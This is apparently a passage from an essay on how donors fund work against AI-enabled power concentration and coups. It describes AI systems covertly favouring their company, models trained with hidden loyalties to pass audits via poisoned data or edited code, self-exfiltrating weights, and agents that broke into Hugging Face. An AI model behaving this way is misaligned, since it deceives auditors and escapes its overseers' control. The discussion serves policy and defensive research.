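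She illustrates this with an invented company called Apex. The American government puts all AI development under a council, where Apex has three of the nine seats and supplies the computer systems. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict a collapse and the proposal fails. Apex's systems have been subtly favouring the company, but nobody with weaker AI can detect it. Apex's executives eventually become strong enough to seize the council by force, but they never need to do so.

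The case for working on the problem is that the harm could be enormous and permanent, that few people are trying to prevent it, and that nearly everyone, including most powerful people, would lose from it. Hadshar takes several objections seriously. One is that concentrated power might reduce other dangers from AI, a point that also came up in the discussion of the coup report. Another is that publicity could give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble in which each side grabs power because it expects the others to. A third is that power may stay spread out without special effort, if AI turns out less capable than expected or if laggards catch up.

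Hadshar thinks "power grabs" is a more provocative phrase than "power concentration" and recommends less adversarial language. That may be why 80,000 Hours now calls the problem "power concentration".

Despite the top rating, the profile advises most people to keep the risk in mind but not work on it directly for now. There are few jobs and no well-tested projects, and clumsy efforts could backfire. Someone well placed to help should probably do so, but a donor who fully agreed with the profile could still spend very little until better projects appeared.

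The ranking is also weaker evidence than if an unconnected group had reached it. Forethought, Coefficient and 80,000 Hours agree partly because their staff read and advise one another. Hadshar co-wrote the coup report, and Forethought's *Donate* credits its research with shaping 80,000 Hours' list. Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' largest funder. The staff of 80,000 Hours may still have judged the arguments for themselves, and they had worried about permanent totalitarian rule before Forethought's report.

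### A more hesitant view of gradual disempowerment

When 80,000 Hours revised its list of problems in 2025, it included gradual disempowerment among its "emerging priorities", a group it considered more speculative. Gradual disempowerment was still in that group in mid-2026, while extreme power concentration came second among the core problems, after AI systems that seek power for themselves.

In its separate profile of gradual disempowerment, 80,000 Hours is unsure how serious the problem is and what anyone could do about it if it is real. It mainly recommends research to understand the problem better, ideally by people who know history, economics or political science as well as AI. It does not estimate how many people do this research. It also considers the objection that losing control might not be so bad, which hardly arises for coups. Benevolent AI systems could run a society in which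 people flourish, or humanity could one day decide it is happy to let AI inherit the future.

The two profiles overlap more than the ranking suggests. Two of Hadshar's three routes, extreme wealth and the loss of shared understanding, don't require anyone to plot. She told Qureshi that these slower changes could be just as dangerous as deliberate power grabs. A researcher studying how governments behave once they no longer depend on taxpayers could reasonably claim to work on either problem. The main difference is that some humans always end up in charge in Hadshar's profile, whereas gradual disempowerment can end with AI systems holding the power.

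Hadshar described further disagreements in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*. People in the field differ on whether they most fear a chief executive or a head of state, and on whether they worry about one ruler or a thousand people with no checks on them. She also found surprisingly little research on how people might lose the ability to make sense of events, although she suspected this was among the most important parts of the problem.

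### People compared with money

80,000 Hours estimates that a "few dozen people at a handful of organisations" work on the problem, even fewer of them full-time. This is the only published estimate of the field's size that covers more than one group. It gives no names or definition, and it deliberately excludes the many lawyers, officials and campaigners who defend democracy in general. Hadshar knows the field from inside, so her estimate is probably reliable for people in her own network and less so for people outside it, such as military lawyers who have never heard of AI safety.

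80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. If "a few dozen" means 36 people who spend half their time on power concentration, that equals 18 full-time workers, or 1.8% of 1,000. This is close to the broad count of donors' money for 2025 (1.6% to 2% of the total) and well above the strict count (0.4% to 0.8%).

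Using Forethought's cost of $317,000 per person leads to a similar estimate. At that rate, the strict count of $2.1 million to $4 million would pay for 7 to 13 people, and the broad count would pay for 25 to 31. OpenMined's engineers received most of the known part of the strict count, but they are probably not among the few dozen people.

In 2025, then, people and papers were ahead of the dedicated money and roughly level with the money in the broad count. The order of events supports this, since both main papers came out before FLI published its awards. General support and private gifts had funded the people who wrote them. Late that year, the head of Forethought wrote in *Forethought has room for more funding* that it might soon have more people it wanted to hire than it could afford. He was asking for donations, so he had a reason to stress this, but he was also in the middle of a hiring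 round and had seen the applicants.

Coups and other deliberate power grabs have drawn more people and money than gradual disempowerment. They have the higher ranking, a dedicated call from Longview and more of Forethought's attention. Forethought considered gradual disempowerment within its scope and invited Douglas to give a seminar, but its staff disagreed about how valuable work on the topic would be. The writing is split more evenly between the two topics. Hadshar's reading list on how power could become concentrated has four items on power grabs and four on economic dominance, including *Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson wrote, co-wrote or was interviewed for three of the eight, so a change in one person's interests could noticeably affect a literature this small.

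In 2026 the money available may have begun to exceed what was needed to pay the people in the field. At Forethought's cost per person, the high estimate of $24 million a year for Longview Philanthropy's call would pay for about 76 people, probably more than the whole field had in 2025. The low estimate would pay for four. Longview wrote in the call that not enough people work on the problem directly, and a member of Coefficient's staff had said much the same in reply to Hadshar's announcement. The staff member thought the risk at least as great as AI takeover, said that people who had plans could apply to Coefficient for money to change careers, and hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on the problem by 2027. The same person expected the first 50 to have a rough time, because so much of the work would be finding out what needed doing.

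## Why statements and grants may differ, and whether they should match

A member of Coefficient's staff publicly called power concentration at least as great a risk as AI takeover, yet Coefficient has no known grant dedicated to preventing power concentration. This gap could reflect inconsistency, delay or good sense. People in and around the field have offered several explanations, and each predicts that donors will fund different work.

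### Slow grants and scarce applicants

The most charitable explanation is that donors take time to fund new ideas. 80,000 Hours says that thinking about the problem is still at a very early stage, and Coefficient's history is consistent with this explanation. Berger and Oehlsen write that when their organisation started on AI safety in 2015, there weren't many obvious things to fund, so it supported academic research, new institutions and training. Its $40 million call for technical research came ten years later. The coup report is only 20 months old. On the same timetable, donors would now be paying a few researchers to think about the problem, mostly through general support, which is roughly what they are doing.

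However, Open Philanthropy was already writing about AI as a tool of social control in 2015. A defender could reply that a general worry about authoritarians gives a grantmaker nothing specific to fund, and that projects only became possible once somebody had worked out how a coup might happen. This reply becomes less convincing as time passes, because Coefficient Giving has spent a year and a half changing how it works so that it can act faster on AI. If delay is the main explanation, dedicated grants should appear in its database by about mid-2027.

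Longview and the same Coefficient staff member point to a shortage of people. If they are right, donors should have money they can't place. There is some sign of this. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours wrote that it knew of only one public grant round, FLI's $4 million programme, but that more money was available privately. Even much older fields may have the same problem. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), staff ask whether global health will have enough fundable projects, and leaders ready to run them, to use the billions that may soon arrive.

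On the other hand, Forethought expected in late 2025 to find more good candidates than it could afford. Donors can also help reduce a shortage. Coefficient recruits founders for AI safety projects that nobody has proposed, and it could do the same for projects to prevent coups. Davidson told AXRP about several jobs that people with existing skills could start on, though someone would have to ask them. A lawyer could draft contracts between AI companies and governments, or find out who has legal authority over the design of an army's robots. An AI researcher could write an agenda for work on hidden loyalties.

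### Hard to influence and easy to make worse

80,000 Hours ranks the problem near the top of its list but doubts that anyone knows how to solve it. The economic forces behind it may be too strong, and people in authority may remove safeguards that become inconvenient. Donors who share these doubts should prefer work that people trying to seize power can't use. 80,000 Hours suggests that audits and transparency rules are safer in this respect than detailed studies of how someone might seize power.

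The strict count would include the riskiest projects but probably miss the safest, because donors would record those as misalignment or security work. In that count, a donor who took coups seriously and was careful about them could look much like one who didn't care.

The problem's difficulty is a weaker excuse for funding nothing at all. 80,000 Hours considers audits and better security inside AI companies quite tractable, and it admits that nobody knows what works because so few people have tried anything. The problem may be hopeless, but donors won't find out unless someone funds attempts to solve it.

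### Fear of taking sides

Berger and Oehlsen want AI safety to keep support from both American parties, and Longview bars partisan proposals. If donors hold back for this reason, they are likely to be most willing to fund work on foreign dictators and least willing to fund work on American presidents.

It is hard to discuss the American case without seeming to take sides. Davidson told AXRP that many commentators think checks on the executive are already eroding in the United States, and he mentioned friction between Donald Trump and the military over protests. Many readers would see a grant to study how a president might misuse an automated army as a grant against Trump, whatever the applicant intended. Good Ventures has also been somewhat cautious about politics. Before the renaming, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures had become willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre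 AI policy grants, case by case, so it had presumably been stricter in the past.

But this explanation doesn't cover coups by company executives, which neither party supports. Work on them is just as hard to find in Coefficient's grants. Berger's stated reason for not spending more on American democracy was that other people already work on it.

Davidson's own solution is to talk, in many settings, about "system integrity" rather than secret loyalties, and about checks and balances rather than executive coups. This is sensible advice, but it would make the strict count even less reliable. A grant for "system integrity in defence procurement" might help prevent a coup, yet a search for the word "coup" would miss it.

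### How much misalignment work already protects against coups

Davidson also gives donors their best reason for not having a separate budget for coup prevention. He thinks most protections work against both misalignment and coups. If he is right, a donor who spends hundreds of millions on misalignment is already a large funder of coup prevention, though the overlap varies a good deal between interventions.

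Securing a model's weights helps against both misalignment and power grabs, because it stops a misaligned system from copying itself to outside computers and stops a foreign army or a private plotter from stealing the model. But Davidson points out that security teams concentrate on people who want to read the weights, whereas a plotter inside the company wants to edit them. Suppose only five people can access a company's best model, and all five report to the chief executive. That makes theft much harder, but the chief executive can still order one of them to add a secret loyalty. The restriction also keeps out rivals and inspectors, which gives him the exclusive access a plotter needs. Guarding against him would take other measures, such as requiring approval for changes from people he can't dismiss, or using chips that regularly check that the running model matches the one auditors tested.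 A security grant aimed only at preventing theft therefore helps against misalignment but might make a company coup slightly easier.

Checking models for secret loyalties is closer to ordinary misalignment research. The main difference is that a misaligned model has to work out for itself how to fool the tests, while a secretly loyal one has a human accomplice who may know the tests and can train it to pass them. Some accomplices could only plant text online and hope it ended up in the training data. Others could add training examples or edit the code. Davidson wants researchers to play attacker and defender under each condition until they know when the defender reliably wins. He thinks far fewer people have worked on this than on accidental misalignment.

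A test that catches a model with an accomplice should usually catch a model acting alone, so this research would also help against misalignment. A test that catches a model acting alone is less likely to catch one with an accomplice. The research could also backfire, because the attackers in each experiment produce instructions for hiding a loyalty. Even a perfect test for hidden loyalties would not flag robots that openly obey the president.

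Davidson sees the clearest conflict in centralising AI development, since a single project could slow the race but would leave whoever ran it without rivals. 80,000 Hours adds that a single project would also mean fewer people had access to AI that can help design biological weapons. Davidson thinks a carefully designed single project could still be an improvement, because little now restrains the heads of AI companies or stops a president from demanding AI without guardrails. But he would prefer several regulated projects, because their AI systems could check each other, which a single project would not allow. Two independent companies could have their systems audit each other for hidden loyalties, and an army could let one company's system control a robot while the other's had the power to shut it down.

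Licensing AI companies could help or harm, depending on who can refuse a licence. If a regulator has to license every company that passes published tests, and courts hear appeals, licensing can slow dangerous work and still leave several companies in business. If a minister can revoke licences at will, companies will compete to please him, perhaps by selling him obedient AI. A donor's records might list support for either kind of law as "AI safety policy".

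The overlap is therefore partial, and a donor could fill some of the gaps cheaply. Suppose a donor spends $20 million on security and audits, and another $2 million would extend those projects to cover insiders and accomplices. That $2 million would probably do more to prevent coups than another $2 million of ordinary auditing. The donor could give it to existing grantees as a supplement, without starting a new programme. The strict count would include it only if the donor recorded its purpose.

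### Donors' ties to AI companies

A less flattering explanation is that donors have too much at stake in AI companies to fund work that treats the companies' leaders as suspects. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation appears in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient. Being turned down may bias her account, but donors' ties to AI companies are easy to establish.

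Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that would reinvest the returns (Coacci, 2025, *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*). They also gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit arm in 2017. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 (Fortune, 2025). He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, and Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX later invested $500 million in the company. FLI's main gift came from a cryptocurrency fortune, though Tallinn sits on its board. Longview advises many donors, any of whom could own shares in AI companies.

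Putting shares in a nonprofit vehicle deals with the most obvious problem, personal profit, but the donor still has a charitable interest in the shares' value. If a $500 million holding falls by a tenth, the donor has $50 million less to give away, so even a perfectly selfless donor has a reason to want the company to do well.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list their relevant relationships and financial interests at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers can then recommend telling the grant's approvers about a conflict, bringing in an independent reviewer, or taking the investigator off the grant. Staff can't trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The rules are reasonable, but the public summary covers Coefficient's team, not the donors whose money the team recommends spending.

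Tallinn accepted in an online discussion that it is fair to criticise someone who worries about AI and invests in it. He said his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that prominent AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, that he gives more when he is richer, and that the world needs his giving most if AI advances quickly. These are arguments for owning the shares, and they don't settle whether an owner will fund the companies' critics. His record is somewhat reassuring, since SFF awarded $1.6 million in 2025 to MIRI, which Transformer names among the groups unlikely to receive much money from sales of Anthropic shares.

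If financial ties were the main explanation, we would expect donors with those ties to avoid research on coups by chief executives but still fund research on coups by presidents and generals. Coefficient has no known grants dedicated to either kind of research. It also recommended Forethought to other donors and published a letter in which Rosenfeld names company chief executives as possible plotters. So the ties probably don't explain most of the gap. They could still influence a grantmaker choosing between two decent projects, one of which would embarrass a former colleague. That influence could be unintentional, and a disclosure list might not reveal it.

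### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the sums at stake are now much larger. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledged shares were worth nearly $80 billion in October (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*) and $112 billion at the offer price a few weeks later (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled who will get the money or when. They may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares. Employees have pledged about $23 billion more, and the company matches their gifts by up to three to one. Some of that money could start going out in spring 2027.

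One thousandth of the founders' pledge would be $112 million, at least 28 times the strict count for 2025. At Forethought's cost per person, that sum would fund about 350 people for a year, in a field that had a few dozen.

The founders may well want to fund this subject. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warning of a concentration of wealth that "will break society". But if he funded it, he would be paying people to find ways to stop someone in his own job from seizing power. Giving away shares also doesn't reduce a chief executive's authority over the company's models. Recipients differ in how they handle such donations. Transformer reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. MIRI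 and the Center for AI Safety have no published policy on donations from these companies' employees.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also commits 5% of the company's shares to a fund the company itself owns, which might make large gifts to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly. Anthropic has ruled out using those shares for lobbying or political giving. Direct payments could help people who lose their wages to AI, but the recipients would then rely on money controlled by an AI company. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about citizens who depend on state payments applies here too, and the recipients couldn't vote out the company as citizens can a government.

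### Is a small share right?

How much to give depends more on what another dollar would achieve than on how frightening the danger is, and Coefficient has good alternatives. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) estimates that Coefficient's earlier funding for GiveWell's recommendations, apparently a little over $1 billion, saved more than 100,000 lives. At that average, $1 million wasted on a poor project about coups could have saved roughly 100 lives. The next $1 million for GiveWell's charities may save fewer, but the comparison shows why a grantmaker might turn down a mediocre proposal on an important subject. If only a few people can lead good projects, the tenth grant may be much worse than the first. A donor could therefore sincerely list power concentration among its three main risks and still give it 1% of the money.

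That argument justifies a very small share for power concentration only if money does far less good there than in the rest of AI safety, though. Suppose each doubling of a field's money does about the same amount of good, which is a common rule of thumb for diminishing returns. The best split between two fields then depends on how much good a doubling does in each. If doubling the money for power concentration did a tenth as much good as doubling it for the rest of AI safety, power concentration should get one dollar in eleven, or 9%. A share of 2% is right only if a doubling does about a fiftieth as much good, and a share of 0.4% only if it does about a 250th.

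Davidson thinks coups are comparable in importance to AI takeover. Someone who agrees, and who thinks most other AI safety work is about takeover, would have to believe that progress on coups costs about 50 times as much to defend giving them 2% of spending. The rule of thumb is unreliable for such a small field, since donors can't quickly double the number of competent people. Private gifts and overlapping misalignment work also mean that true spending is higher than the counts suggest, but a factor of 50 is a lot for these caveats to explain.

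Small trials are also valuable beyond their immediate results, because they can identify projects worth funding at a larger scale. Suppose a $1 million trial has a one in five chance of finding a project that could use $20 million and do twice as much good with it as the donor's other grants. Success would be worth an extra $20 million of ordinary grants, so the trial is worth $4 million on average. These figures are invented, but if the real ones are similar, limited capacity is a reason to make small grants rather than none. The low share of funding for this work was easier to defend in 2025, when the main papers were new, than it will be if the share is still as low in 2027.

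### A few donors deciding for the field

Coefficient supplied about 69% of the AI safety money counted for 2025, so its opinion of these arguments largely determines how much the whole field spends on power concentration and gradual disempowerment. In a post quoted by Transformer, its staff concede that Coefficient has "a concentrated share" of the field's funding and ask new donors to "correct our blind spots".

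Critics say that one grantmaker's decision can determine whether an organisation survives, and that grantees adjust their plans accordingly. An adviser to large donors recalls strategy meetings in which people asked what Coefficient would think. Relying on one donor is also financially risky, as nonprofits that had counted on grants from Bankman-Fried's foundation learned when FTX collapsed. The 2025 grants are some evidence for the critics' view, since the only known awards from a programme on power concentration came from FLI, which gets most of its money elsewhere.

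The comparison with political power is limited, because a foundation can't arrest anyone and other rich people can set up their own. Berger told Smith that philanthropy is well suited to causes with a strong ethical argument but no majority of voters and no market behind them. Most voters in most democracies already oppose dictatorship, but few have an opinion about who should be able to edit a model's weights, so his argument could justify funding work on that question.

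Coefficient also funds people who disagree with it. Berger and Oehlsen mention that it funded two groups that reached opposing conclusions about whether AI helps people make biological weapons, and an essay contest whose top prize went to a paper that strongly challenged their views. This is good evidence that the organisation tolerates dissent, though it still chooses which disagreements to fund.

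More donors would help unusual projects get funded. If a good but odd proposal has a 40% chance of funding from any one donor, it has a 92% chance of funding from at least one of five who judge independently. But a harmful proposal with a 10% chance at each donor would also have a 41% chance of finding a backer among the five. This risk matters more for research on coups than for most subjects, because careless work could give plotters ideas. Donors can reduce it by sharing their assessments, but then their judgements are no longer independent, and the odd proposal's chances fall as well.

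Anthropic's shareholders may not add many independent judges. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of the company's executives, so some of the new donors will probably follow its advice. Berger, however, told him that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Transformer warns that many of the nonprofits that monitor Anthropic already share a worldview with its staff. The new money also ties the field to the companies' share prices. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises this concern. The nonprofit is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. If AI shares crashed, groups like Redwood could lose much of their expected funding just as the companies they investigate came under pressure to cut their own spending on safety.
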